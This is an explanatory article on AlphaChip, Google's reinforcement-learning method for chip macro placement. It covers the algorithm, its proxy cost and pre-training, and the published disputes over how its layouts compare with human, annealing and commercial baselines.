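# AlphaChip, Google's reinforcement-learning method for chip placement

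## The placement problem and how AlphaChip solves it step by step

AlphaChip is a reinforcement-learning method for deciding where to place the large components of a computer chip. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues (2020) at Google first described the method in a preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) then published a revised account in Nature, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. Google released code in January 2022 as *Circuit Training*, by Guadarrama, Yue and colleagues (2021). Google DeepMind introduced the name AlphaChip in 2024, in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

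### Macros, standard cells and the price of checking a layout

Engineers divide a modern chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a compute unit, and lay out each one separately. A block contains two kinds of component. Standard cells are small logic gates, and one block can hold millions of them. Macros are large pre-designed pieces, typically memory arrays, and a block holds up to a few hundred. The netlist records the components and the connections between them, called nets. Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros. Commercial place-and-route software then fits the standard cells around them and draws the wires.

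Macros are handled separately from standard cells because of their size. A standard cell is so small that a placement program can treat it as a point and lose little accuracy. A macro takes up a visible part of the canvas (the block's rectangle), and a badly placed one blocks wires and pushes related logic apart.

Signals take more time and energy to cross longer wires, so placing connected components far apart makes a chip slower and increases its power use. But packing everything tightly can cause congestion, where a region doesn't have room for all the wires that need to cross it. The software then has to route wires around the region or fails to route them at all, and the block may have to grow. Designers express speed as timing slack, the margin by which signals arrive in time. They summarise violations using worst negative slack (WNS), which is the slack of the latest signal, and total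 negative slack (TNS), which is the sum over all late signals.

Measuring all this properly is slow because the place-and-route tool must position millions of cells, build the network that distributes the clock signal, route every net and then rework parts of the result to repair timing. Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote in the Nature paper that this takes up to 72 hours per layout. The chip-design specialist Groeneveld estimated four to eight hours in conference slides from 2022. Reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of scored examples. Ten thousand evaluations run one after another would take 82 years at 72 hours each, and more than four years even at four hours each.

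AlphaChip therefore trains on a proxy cost, a quick estimate of layout quality that Groeneveld estimates takes about one second per layout. Even at that speed, trying every layout is impossible. According to the Nature paper, there are more than 10^2,500 ways to place 1,000 clusters of components on a grid of 1,000 cells, compared with about 10^360 positions in Go.

### One episode, from empty canvas to score

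Before training, the program shrinks the problem. A partitioning tool called hMETIS groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters, cutting as few nets as it can. The program also divides the canvas into a grid, choosing the numbers of rows and columns that waste the least space, with at most 128 of each and about 30 on average. For example, the small open-source processor design Ariane has 133 macros. For a 45-nanometre version of it, TILOS AI Institute's *Our Progress*, a log of attempts to reproduce the method, records a grid of 21 by 24 cells and 738 clusters.

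Next the program sorts the macros from largest to smallest, so that it does not run out of room for a big one later. It breaks ties with a topological sort, which follows the connections in the netlist and tends to put connected macros one after another. In Ariane all macros have the same size, so the topological sort alone determines the order. Mirhoseini and colleagues considered having the program learn the order as well, but that would have made the search much larger, and the simple rule worked.

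An episode is one complete layout. At each step the agent, a neural network that Google normally trains on other blocks beforehand, takes in the netlist, the positions so far and the next macro to place. It outputs a probability for every grid cell. A mask then rules out cells where the macro would overlap another, where the designers have blocked the area, or where density (the share of a cell's area that components fill) would exceed 0.6. In the Nature version, the program draws one of the remaining cells at random according to the probabilities, whereas in the preprint it takes the most probable one. The random draw is useful in training because a policy that always picks the most probable cell learns nothing about the alternatives.

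AlphaChip uses this one-at-a-time procedure, which the placement problem doesn't require, because it makes hard limits easy to enforce. The program checks those limits before every move.

After the last macro is placed, a force-directed method places the clusters. Google distributes this step only as a compiled program, so Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, had to reconstruct how it works. All clusters start in the centre of the canvas while the macros stay fixed. Nets act as springs that pull connected components together, and overlapping components repel each other. The program repeatedly moves each cluster a short, capped distance in the direction of the total force on it, and cancels any move that would leave the canvas. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, recommend a newer placement program, DREAMPlace,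 for this step in new work, and keep the old one for exact reproduction.

The agent now receives a reward equal to the negative of the proxy cost. Every earlier step earned zero, so in Ariane the agent gets only this one score for all 133 decisions.

The program then updates the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training rule that limits how far one batch of experience can move a policy. It maximises

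L(θ) = E[ min( ρₜ·Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aₜ ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights and E for an average over the recorded steps. The ratio ρₜ is the probability the new policy gives the chosen grid cell, divided by the probability the old policy gave it. The advantage Aₜ is how much better the layout's score was than the score predicted at that point by a second network, the value network. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and Google's guide *Circuit training at scale with Ariane RISC-V* sets ε to 0.2.

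Suppose the old policy gave a cell a probability of 0.10, the program sampled that cell, and the layout turned out better than expected. The objective rises until the new probability reaches 0.12, then stays flat, so one lucky layout cannot change the policy much. If the layout turned out worse than expected, lowering the probability below 0.08 doesn't increase the objective further.

PPO learns only from layouts that the current policy made, so the program discards the episodes after each round of updates. Training therefore needs a lot of computation. The guide's settings for Ariane, a fairly small block, are 1,024 episodes per round and 200 rounds, or about 205,000 complete layouts.

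When training ends, the program shifts each macro to the nearest legal position (in the Nature paper, by snapping it to the power grid) and freezes it there. It then discards the clusters, and the place-and-route tool positions the individual standard cells and measures the result.

### What the proxy cost adds up

Wirelength comes first. For each net the program draws the smallest box around the net's pins and takes half the box's perimeter:

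HPWL = (max x − min x + 1) + (max y − min y + 1)

A net with pins at (2,3), (5,9) and (7,4) has x values from 2 to 7 and y values from 3 to 9, so its half-perimeter wirelength is (7 − 2 + 1) + (9 − 3 + 1) = 6 + 7 = 13. Both Google papers include the "+1" terms. Without them the result would be 11, which is the length of the shortest wiring along grid lines, with a junction at (5,4). For nets with many pins, the half-perimeter underestimates the length of the wire, and a correction factor raises the figure. The program adds up the wirelengths of all nets and normalises the sum.

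To estimate congestion, the program routes every net by a crude fixed rule (an L-shape if the net touches two grid cells) and adds up how much of each cell's horizontal and vertical wiring capacity the nets use. The congestion cost is the average over the most congested cells, the top 10% in the papers and the top 5% in the released code. The density cost is the average density of the fullest 10% of cells.

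The formula that combines these parts changed over time. The preprint's reward has two parts, with density only as a hard limit:

R = −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion, subject to density ≤ 0.6

The Nature paper keeps the hard limit and also subtracts density as a third term, again with a weight of 0.01. The released code has the same three parts but far larger weights. Google's guide lists nine Ariane runs, one of which reached a wirelength cost of 0.0977, a density cost of 0.5109 and a congestion cost of 0.8684. With a weight of 0.5 on each of the last two, the total is

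0.0977 + 0.5 × 0.5109 + 0.5 × 0.8684 ≈ 0.787

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a paper they revised in late 2025, computed this total themselves. They took the density weight of 0.5 from Google engineers' advice; the code's default is 1.0. The choice makes quite a difference to what the number means:

| Density weight | Congestion weight | Origin of the weights | Total for this layout | Share from wirelength |
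|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Text of the Nature paper | 0.111 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Google's guide, as the Nature paper's values | 0.236 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Google engineers' advice | 0.787 | 12% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | Default in the released code | 1.043 | 9% |

Google's documents give different weights for the Nature paper, as the first two rows show. Differences between layouts affect training more than totals do, but they follow a similar pattern. Across Google's nine runs, the standard deviation was 0.0036 for wirelength and 0.0647 for congestion. Congestion therefore moves the total about nine times as much as wirelength does when its weight is 0.5, but less than a fifth as much when its weight is 0.01. With the first set of weights, an agent mostly shortens wires, while with the last two it mostly clears crowded regions. Google says it increased the weights because this made training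 from scratch on Ariane more stable.

The version with two weights of 0.5 has since served as the public score in a macro placement contest. *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*, by naveenvenkat, describes the contest from the winning team's side.

### Does a lower proxy cost mean a better chip?

The method needs the proxy to rank layouts roughly as the final measurements would. Cheng and colleagues tested this on Ariane in an academic 7-nanometre technology. They collected 30 layouts from the released code, all with a proxy cost below 1.0, ran each through the full place-and-route flow, and computed Kendall rank correlations between the proxy and the final measurements. The Kendall correlation is 1 if both measures rank every pair of layouts in the same order, 0 if they do so for half the pairs, and −1 if they do so for none.

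| Final measurement | Correlation with proxy cost | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.40 | 70% |
| Power | 0.32 | 66% |
| WNS | 0.05 | 53% |
| TNS | 0.09 | 55% |

With 30 layouts, chance alone produces correlations of around 0.13 in either direction. The correlations for wirelength and power are well outside that range, and the two for timing are not. So among good layouts of this design, the proxy gives some information about wirelength and power and almost none about timing. This is not very surprising, because no term in the cost measures timing. Mirhoseini and colleagues use wirelength as a stand-in for timing, but in this sample the wirelength term alone had a correlation of −0.002 with WNS.

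The group's first study, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, had used 15 layouts of Ariane in 45-nanometre technology, with proxy costs below 0.9. The correlations were 0.26 for routed wirelength, 0.05 for power, 0.20 for WNS and 0.05 for TNS. Goldie and colleagues replied with several objections:

- The correlations are weak but positive for everything except standard-cell area, which the method treats as a constraint and does not optimise.
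- Weak proxies are normal in machine learning. Language models train on guessing the next word, which is also a noisy signal.
- The cut-off at 0.9 has no justification and leaves out most of the layouts in the study's own main comparison.
- One design in an old technology proves little, and the congestion and density weights probably need adjusting for it.
- The developers of AutoDMP, a placement program from Nvidia, used similar proxy costs and found that they do correlate with final measurements.

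The first objection is too strong for a sample of only 15 layouts. Chance alone produces correlations of around 0.19 in a sample that small, so the 2023 figures cannot show whether a weak positive relation exists.

The cut-off is a stronger objection, since a narrow range of costs lowers any correlation, and a proxy may well distinguish terrible layouts from decent ones even if it can't rank the decent ones. But a trained agent's layouts fall within a narrow range. In nine training runs on the 7-nanometre Ariane, the final costs were all between 0.934 and 0.965. The proxy doesn't obviously predict timing better over a wider range, either. In Cheng and colleagues' full comparison on that design, a human expert's layout had the highest proxy cost, 1.461, and the smallest timing violations.

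The later study also answers the complaint about old technology, though it still tests only one design. The point about weights remains open, because nobody in this exchange has shown how well a carefully tuned proxy would do. The weights can evidently affect timing. In a test on one block of Google's TPU (its in-house AI chip), Mirhoseini and colleagues found that a congestion weight of 0.1 gave the best compromise and also improved WNS and TNS.

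The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. In the *Circuit Training* FAQ, Google warns that proxy costs can differ significantly from the final measurements and that designers do not base real decisions on them. A low proxy cost is evidence that the optimiser works, but judging the quality of the layout requires the place-and-route tool.

### Did the method lean on an earlier placement?

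A second dispute concerns AlphaChip's input. The software that turns a circuit description into gates can also give each component a rough position. Google's released code used these positions when grouping standard cells into clusters, a step the Nature paper does not mention. This raised the suspicion that AlphaChip was partly refining a layout that other software had already produced.

In 2023 Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested the effect of the initial placement on the 45-nanometre Ariane design by putting every component on the same point, in three variants. Routed wirelength was 7% to 10% shorter with the real positions than in these runs. Goldie and colleagues objected that the agent never receives the positions. They said the code used them only to even out the sizes of the clusters, and that stacking every component on one point makes this step produce useless clusters. They argued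 that a fair test would skip the step, and ran one on a TPU block, with hMETIS set to produce evenly sized clusters from the start. Without the initial placement, wirelength was 0.8% shorter and total negative slack (TNS) about 5% worse, which they interpreted as no loss.

The critics' retest supports the developers' result, which alone would be weak evidence because it came from one block that they chose and measured themselves. Cheng and colleagues repeated their experiment on the 7-nanometre Ariane with newer code and twice as many training rounds, and added a variant with no positions at all. The run with real positions had the longest wires of the five, by 3% to 8%, but Cheng and colleagues judged the final measurements very similar overall. Each variant had only one run, and repeated runs of the method on this design differ by a percent or two, so the retest is not enough to conclude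 that initial positions do harm. The earlier 10% loss seems to have been particular to the older code, the shorter training or the 45-nanometre design, but the retest does not show which.

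## How AlphaChip learns from earlier chips

According to Mirhoseini and colleagues, AlphaChip is new in that practice on some blocks makes it faster and better at placing others. Most placement programs keep nothing from one block to the next. Everything described so far would also work without this practice, for an agent that starts each new block with random weights.

### Why experience is hard to carry over

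In Go, the board, stones and rules are the same in every game. Mirhoseini and colleagues compare chip placement to a game in which all of these change. The pieces are macros, which vary in number, size and connections. The board is a canvas whose shape and grid differ from block to block. The conditions for winning vary because designers weigh wirelength, congestion and density differently. The varying number of macros is also a technical obstacle, because an ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and can't take in a netlist with 133 macros and then one with 300.

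The developers began with a simpler task, predicting the proxy cost of a finished layout. They reasoned that a network that could predict this cost for an unfamiliar block must have learned features that matter on any block. Prediction also let them compare network designs without having a reinforcement-learning agent explore a huge number of layouts for each one.

Google's researchers built a dataset of 10,000 layouts, 2,000 for each of five TPU blocks. They trained a simple agent with different random seeds and with congestion weights from 0 to 1, and saved its layouts at various points during training. Early layouts were close to random and later ones were good, so the dataset covered a wide range of quality. The network learned to predict the wirelength and congestion terms of each layout's proxy cost.

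### Inside the network

The main part is a graph neural network, a type of network that works on objects and the connections between them. Mirhoseini and colleagues call theirs Edge-GNN. Its objects, or nodes, are the macros and the clusters of standard cells. For each node, the network turns five features (type, width, height and the x and y coordinates) into a list of 32 numbers, called an embedding. It then repeats two updates:

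eᵢⱼ = fc(vᵢ, vⱼ, wᵢⱼ)

vᵢ = mean of eᵢⱼ over all neighbours j

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the embeddings of two connected nodes, wᵢⱼ is the weight of their connection, a single number, and fc is a small trained network. fc takes in 32 + 32 + 1 = 65 numbers and returns 32, which become the embedding of the connection. Each node's new embedding is then the average of the embeddings of its connections. After one round, a macro's embedding reflects its direct neighbours, and after two rounds it also reflects their neighbours.

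The program uses the same fc for every connection, so fc's roughly 2,000 weights work for a netlist of any size. In the developers' tests, Edge-GNN was also less prone than a standard graph network to overfitting, or learning peculiarities of the training blocks that don't hold elsewhere.

In the Nature paper, the connections between nodes carry some information about timing. A connection's weight depends on how many registers (circuits that hold a signal until the next clock tick) lie between the two nodes. The weight is 1 if there are none and halves with each register, and the program ignores pairs more than four registers apart. Cheng and colleagues point out that the released code counts only direct connections.

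To choose a position, the agent combines the embedding of the macro it is about to place, a summary of general data about the block, and the average of all connection embeddings, which summarises the netlist. The general data include the canvas size, the numbers of grid rows, grid columns, nets, macros and clusters, and the wiring capacity that the manufacturing process allows in each direction.

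Two networks use the result. The policy network starts from a 4-by-4 grid and doubles its resolution five times to produce a probability for each cell of a 128-by-128 grid. Blocks with smaller grids use only a corner of this full grid, and the program masks the rest. Ariane's grid of 21 by 24 cells takes up about 3% of the full grid. The value network predicts the reward from the current position as a single number.

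After the prediction task, the developers removed the network's prediction layer and used the rest as the agent's encoder, which turns a block and a partial layout into numbers.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and starting from scratch

The agent then trains on placement itself. In pre-training, it places several blocks during the same run and adjusts its weights to raise the average reward across them. Fine-tuning continues the training on the one block the designers want to place. According to Google's *Pre-Training Instruction*, both use the same code and differ only in the number of netlists and the order.

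Designers can use the method in three ways. They can apply a pre-trained agent to a new block without further training. Mirhoseini and colleagues call this zero-shot placement, and it takes less than a second. They can fine-tune the agent on the block for some hours. Or they can train an agent from scratch, starting from random weights without pre-training.

### The original evidence

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested transfer on four TPU blocks and on Ariane. For each of the five, they pre-trained the agent only on other blocks. In every case, 12 hours of fine-tuning gave a lower proxy cost than 24 hours of training from scratch.

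Goldie and colleagues report that on Ariane, an agent trained from scratch needed about 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained agent produced in 6. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported the same eightfold saving in the preprint. Pre-training itself took 48 hours in the Nature paper's main experiments, so if the Ariane figures are typical, it saves time overall only when a team has at least two blocks to place.

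Some of what the agent learns from earlier chips is visible in its layouts. Without fine-tuning, the pre-trained agent left an open area in the middle of Ariane for the standard cells and put the macros around it, which shortens the wires. An agent trained from scratch took many hours to reach this arrangement.

The developers also varied the number of TPU blocks used for pre-training. They used sets of 2, 5 and 20 blocks, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones, and tested the agents on a TPU block outside all three sets. They chose blocks that differed in function, such as computation cores, memory controllers and network blocks, and in how much of the canvas their macros filled. Pre-training on more blocks gave lower placement costs, both without fine-tuning and after equal hours of fine-tuning. With 2 blocks, the agent soon overfitted and its layouts of the test block got worse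 as pre-training went on, while overfitting took much longer to appear with 20 blocks.

The developers used one worker (a graphics processor with ten ordinary processors) per training block, so the largest set's advantage may come partly from having ten times the hardware of the smallest. The overfitting suggests that extra hardware alone wouldn't have helped the 2-block agent, since it got worse with more training. But all three curves come from a single test block, and they show proxy costs, not final measurements.

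In *Scalability and Generalization of Circuit Training for Chip Floorplanning*, Google researchers Yue, Songhori and colleagues (2022) pre-trained an agent on seven slices of a block and fine-tuned it on the eighth. Training from scratch took five times longer to reach a high-quality layout. This transfer is easier than the one in the Nature paper, because slices of one block resemble each other more than a memory controller resembles a computation core.

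Cheng and colleagues interpreted the 2022 study as showing that the final layouts were similar with and without pre-training. In its 2022 guide for Ariane, Google also described results from training from scratch as comparable to or better than the fine-tuned results in the Nature paper. So by 2022, Google's evidence supported using pre-training to save time on such blocks, but gave less reason to expect a better final layout.

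### The dispute over the 2023 study

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, the University of California San Diego group trained AlphaChip from scratch on every design. Goldie and colleagues replied that this removed the method's main advantage. They compared it to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by a version that had never seen a game of Go. Goldie repeated the objection in her 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision-Making*.

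The critics said they skipped pre-training because the released code had no scripts for it and Google's own documents suggested that training from scratch worked about as well. Goldie and colleagues answered that the code had always supported pre-training, which only means running the method on several examples.

Both sides have a point about the code. It could run several netlists, but that didn't amount to a tested procedure, and outsiders had no access to the TPU blocks Google had trained on. The Go comparison is overstated, because an agent trained from scratch on Ariane still practises on some 200,000 layouts of that block. It has no experience of other blocks, and only an experiment can show how much that matters.

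The experiment became possible in August 2024, when Google released a checkpoint, a file with the weights of an agent pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Google also published instructions for pre-training.

### The 2025 retest on Ariane

Cheng and colleagues first tested Ariane in 45, 12 and 7 nanometre manufacturing technologies. In each, they compared training from scratch, fine-tuning Google's checkpoint, and fine-tuning an agent they had pre-trained themselves. To pre-train this agent, they followed the 2022 study and made seven variants of Ariane. They kept the logic the same but mirrored the positions of the block's outer connections or shifted them along the edge by 3% of its length.

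Training from scratch reached a good layout about as quickly as fine-tuning did in all three technologies, so the fivefold and eightfold savings did not reappear. One possible reason is that training from scratch has improved since the Nature paper, which leaves less for pre-training to add. Heavier cost weights made training from scratch more stable, and Google kept changing the code for years afterwards.

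The final costs hardly differed either. In the 7-nanometre version, fine-tuning Google's checkpoint gave 0.950 and training from scratch gave 0.965. But nine runs from scratch on this design averaged 0.949, so the small advantage is well within normal variation. The group's own pre-trained agent reached 0.967, so pre-training on seven near-copies of Ariane brought no visible benefit on Ariane itself.

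### Larger blocks

The results differ on designs with more macros. Cheng and colleagues also compared training from scratch with starting from Google's checkpoint on two larger open-source designs, BlackParrot and MemPool Group. The table includes two of the Ariane versions for comparison. Negative changes are improvements from pre-training.

| Design | Technology | Macros | Proxy cost from scratch | Proxy cost, fine-tuned checkpoint | Change in cost | Change in routed wirelength |
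|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 12 nm | 133 | 0.704 | 0.695 | −1% | −2% |
| Ariane | 7 nm | 133 | 0.965 | 0.950 | −2% | −1% |
| BlackParrot | 45 nm | 220 | 1.057 | 0.970 | −8% | −31% |
| BlackParrot | 12 nm | 220 | 0.940 | 0.825 | −12% | −16% |
| BlackParrot | 7 nm | 220 | 1.044 | 0.908 | −13% | −22% |
| MemPool Group | 45 nm | 324 | 1.280 | 1.108 | −13% | −6% |
| MemPool Group | 12 nm | 324 | 1.107 | 0.943 | −15% | −10% |
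| MemPool Group | 7 nm | 324 | training failed | 1.063 | – | – |

These figures are the strongest public evidence that experience with earlier chips helps AlphaChip place new ones, though Cheng and colleagues report them mainly to compare AlphaChip with other programs. The gains on the larger designs are many times the 1% by which repeated runs on Ariane typically vary, but nobody has measured that variation on the larger designs. The gains also appear in the wires that the place-and-route tool drew. Total negative slack improved in four of the five larger cases where both runs worked.

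The checkpoint also helped on 45-nanometre designs of a different kind from Google's, although Goldie and colleagues describe all their work as being on 7-nanometre and newer processes. The objection that the 2023 study left out pre-training was therefore largely right for large blocks, where the omission held the method back, but pre-training seems to have mattered little for Ariane.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a version of Ariane with 532 macros, equivalent to four copies of the original side by side. Training from scratch failed in three attempts. Google's checkpoint converged (its results improved and then levelled off) and reached a cost of 0.707. An agent that the group pre-trained on six variants of the single and doubled Ariane also converged, at a cost of 0.772.

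The group pre-trained its agent on pieces of the design it was to place. That agent started from a better position than Google's pre-trained agent and improved sharply at around 50 hours, but gained only another 4% over the next 125 hours. Google's agent, pre-trained on 20 different TPU blocks, ended up 8% better. This fits the Nature paper's claim that variety matters, although each result comes from one run and Google may have spent far more computation on its checkpoint.

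The failures from scratch are weaker evidence than they look, because Cheng and colleagues stopped each of those runs after 200 rounds of training but gave the pre-trained agents 400. They also found that a run can converge once and fail when repeated on the same machine with the same netlist and seed. Pre-training clearly made success more likely here, but a longer run from scratch might have worked.

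### When pre-training itself fails

Researchers outside Google have had less success pre-training the agent. Cheng and colleagues tried pre-training on five sets of mirrored and shifted variants of the 45-nanometre MemPool Group. Training converged on the sets of three and four variants but failed on the set of seven and both sets of five. With the 12-nanometre version, it failed on all five sets. In a separate test using one netlist at a time, pre-training worked for the versions of Ariane with 133 and 266 macros but not for the one with 532.

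Cheng and colleagues conclude that greater diversity leads to failure. That is possible, but the larger sets may have failed because the agent saw too little of each variant. They divided roughly 250 data-collecting processes among the variants, so each variant got 84 in the set of three and only 36 in the set of seven. The runs on MemPool Group were also short, at 50 rounds, and Cheng and colleagues leave open how much more computation would be enough.

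These failures show that the published recipe is fragile, and that a company without Google's checkpoint can't count on training its own. They do not contradict Google's success with 20 blocks, for which it used 20 graphics processors, compared with eight in the retest.

Later research has tried to transfer a model of the reward instead of the agent. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on 50 expert-assisted layouts of a single design, then used it without retraining to guide agents on other designs. They tested how often the model scored the expert's position for a macro above randomly chosen legal positions. One variant, trained on the 133-macro Ariane, was almost perfect on that design and did very well on a nearly identical 136-macro version. When trained on superblue1 instead, it was again almost perfect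 on its training design but considerably less accurate on the dissimilar superblue18, a weakness that testing only on the two Ariane versions would not have revealed. Another variant was less accurate on the training designs but held up much better on superblue18.

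## How its layouts compare with those of experts and other programs

In their Nature paper, Mirhoseini and colleagues say AlphaChip's layouts are better than or comparable to human ones on every key metric. Their main evidence is a table of five TPU blocks.

### Five TPU blocks

Google's researchers pre-trained the agent on 20 TPU blocks and fine-tuned it for up to six hours on each of five other blocks. The human layouts came from the production design of the previous TPU generation, which Google's physical design team had refined over several months. The comparison also includes RePlAce, an academic program that treats components as electric charges that repel each other and moves them all at once. All the figures come from a commercial place-and-route tool.

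Each cell below gives the figures for AlphaChip, the humans and RePlAce, in that order. Lower is always better.

| Block | WNS (ps) | TNS (ns) | Area (mm²) | Power (W) | Wirelength (m) | Horizontal congestion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 / 136 / 374 | 23.3 / 47.6 / 233.7 | 1.682 / 1.681 / 1.693 | 3.59 / 3.74 / 3.70 | 51.3 / 51.1 / 52.1 | 0.34 / 0.13 / 1.82 |
| 2 | 59 / 75 / 97 | 170 / 98.1 / 6.6 | 0.695 / 0.830 / 0.786 | 3.13 / 3.56 / 3.52 | 59.1 / 62.9 / 61.1 | 0.45 / 0.23 / 1.58 |
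| 3 | 11 / 18 / 193 | 2.2 / 0.2 / 3.9 | 0.868 / 0.870 / 0.867 | 1.38 / 1.42 / 1.36 | 20.80 / 20.74 / 18.84 | 0.04 / 0.22 / 0.19 |
| 4 | 52 / 58 / 58 | 0.7 / 17.9 / 11.2 | 0.943 / 0.948 / 0.944 | 2.21 / 2.17 / 2.21 | 28.5 / 29.2 / 27.4 | 0.03 / 0.00 / 0.03 |
| 5 | 68 / 107 / 156 | 141 / 97.2 / 254.6 | 1.472 / 1.481 / 1.477 | 3.28 / 3.23 / 3.24 | 36.6 / 38.0 / 31.8 | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.04 |

AlphaChip beat the human designers on WNS in all five blocks, on area in four, on power in three, on wirelength in three and on TNS in two. Many of the gaps are tiny. "Comparable" fairly describes AlphaChip's wirelength in block 3, but it overstates the TNS result in block 2, where AlphaChip's violations were 73% larger.

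AlphaChip's most impressive result is its WNS, which was better on all five blocks. If neither side had an advantage, that would happen only about 3% of the time. But timing varies between runs, and the table has only one layout per method and block. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip nine times on the 7-nanometre Ariane, WNS varied from 97 to 198 ps and TNS from 60 to 355 ns. Mirhoseini and colleagues also got the human figures from the TPU team, which they note may have used a slightly different version of the measuring tool.

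RePlAce had the shortest wires in blocks 3, 4 and 5, but Mirhoseini and colleagues rank it well below AlphaChip because they consider a layout unusable if its WNS is far above 150 ps or its congestion is over 1%. RePlAce failed this test on blocks 1, 2 and 3, while AlphaChip and the humans passed on all five. However, Google ran RePlAce without its option for optimising timing.

### Annealing and a blind comparison

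Simulated annealing starts from a complete layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every improvement and accepts changes that worsen the layout less often as the search goes on. For the preprint, Mirhoseini and colleagues ran 128 annealing searches per block with different settings and kept the best result. They report that the annealed layouts had on average 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's, although annealing ran for 18 hours and AlphaChip for at most six. Their figures for the individual blocks give somewhat larger averages, about 17% and 27%. Both quantities are parts of the proxy cost, and the preprint gives no final measurements for the annealed layouts.

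In May 2020, Google also compared AlphaChip with human experts and two leading commercial programs on 20 TPU blocks. Goldie and colleagues described this study four years later. The engineer responsible for each block ranked its layouts by their final measurements without knowing which method had made them, and seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat the other on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4.

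This is the best evidence in AlphaChip's favour, since the judges used final measurements and the scores are too lopsided to be explained by luck. But nobody outside Google can check it. Goldie and colleagues don't name the programs or give any measurements, and say that vendors' licences forbid publishing such comparisons. They also give no score against the humans, and say only that AlphaChip made the best layout most often, followed by the humans and then the commercial programs.

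### A challenge from inside Google

In 2022, Google researchers and outside co-authors challenged the annealing comparison in a draft, *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, which Google never approved for publication. According to Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, they gave annealing two more kinds of move and a better starting layout, and compared it with AlphaChip on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from 2004. Annealing typically did better with the same cost function and equal computing time.

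Goldie and colleagues reply that a committee at Google reviewed the draft and found its conclusions "not scientifically backed by the experiments". They say they gave the committee short scripts that produced much better AlphaChip results than the draft reported, and that these beat the draft's simulated annealing results. The committee, which they call independent, belonged to their employer, and its finding became public through a sworn statement in a lawsuit against Google.

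This leaves the draft's figures for AlphaChip in doubt, but it doesn't settle whether the improved annealing is better, because outsiders could implement that method from the draft's description and run their own comparison.

### The 2023 study and the objections to it

*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, by a group at the University of California San Diego, compared AlphaChip with other methods on Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool Group, each in 45- and 12-nanometre technology. According to Markov's summary, CMP, a commercial placement program by Cadence, produced the best layouts, followed by annealing and then AlphaChip.

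The group's senior author, Andrew Kahng, is also a senior author of RePlAce, so he had a stake in one of AlphaChip's competitors. But Goldie and colleagues point out that in his own study, RePlAce lost to AlphaChip and produced no layout in two of the six cases.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who were defending their own work and their employer's, raised several objections besides the missing pre-training. One was that the study used less computing power than the Nature paper, with 26 processes collecting layouts instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. For the 2025 retest, Cheng and colleagues increased the collecting processes to 256 but kept the 8 graphics processors, because Google's researchers had recommended a setup of that size in 2022. This seems to have been enough on Google's own 7-nanometre version of Ariane, where AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.772 from scratch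 and 0.761 with the checkpoint, both better than the 0.787 from Google's published run.

Goldie and colleagues also objected that the group stopped training too early in all four cases for which it had published training curves. The group answered that Google's instructions did not call for longer training. It then trained for twice the recommended number of rounds anyway, which improved some final measurements, worsened others and left the ranking unchanged.

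The objection about old technology was reasonable, because wiring problems in 45-nanometre chips differ from those in Google's chips. Cheng and colleagues responded by adding 7-nanometre designs.

Goldie and colleagues argued that it was unfair to compare AlphaChip with secret commercial software that was released years later and might have copied it. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested versions of CMP from Cadence's 2019 and 2020 releases on the 7-nanometre Ariane. Both produced wires about 13% shorter than the fine-tuned AlphaChip's, but AlphaChip had the better TNS. The 2019 version predates the AlphaChip preprint, so its shorter wires on this design could not have come from copying Google's publication.

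### Markov's article

In a 2024 article with no new experiments, Markov drew on *Stronger Baselines* and the 2023 study to conclude that AlphaChip lags behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. Goldie and colleagues object that he did not disclose that he had co-written *Stronger Baselines*, one of his two supposedly separate evaluations. They add that he did not disclose his senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing design software.

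These omissions weaken his article as an independent judgement, but some of its arguments don't depend on his authority. One is that Google used RePlAce in a way its developers never intended. RePlAce works best when it can move millions of small components, but Google gave it standard cells already grouped into clusters. The Nature paper confirms that all the competing methods received the clustered netlist. Markov also complains that the paper doesn't describe the human designers' qualifications or effort, and nobody has supplied this information.

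His objection to the area results, that placement cannot change area because the components keep their sizes, is less convincing. The place-and-route tool resizes gates and adds new ones to fix timing problems, and in the 2025 retest standard-cell area differed by up to 4% between layouts of the same design.

Markov goes further and alleges cherry-picking, misreporting and probable leakage, meaning that Google may have pre-trained the agent on blocks similar to the test blocks. Goldie and colleagues deny all of this and say he offers no evidence. Markov acknowledges that nobody can check for leakage by comparing the two sets of blocks, because Google has not released them.

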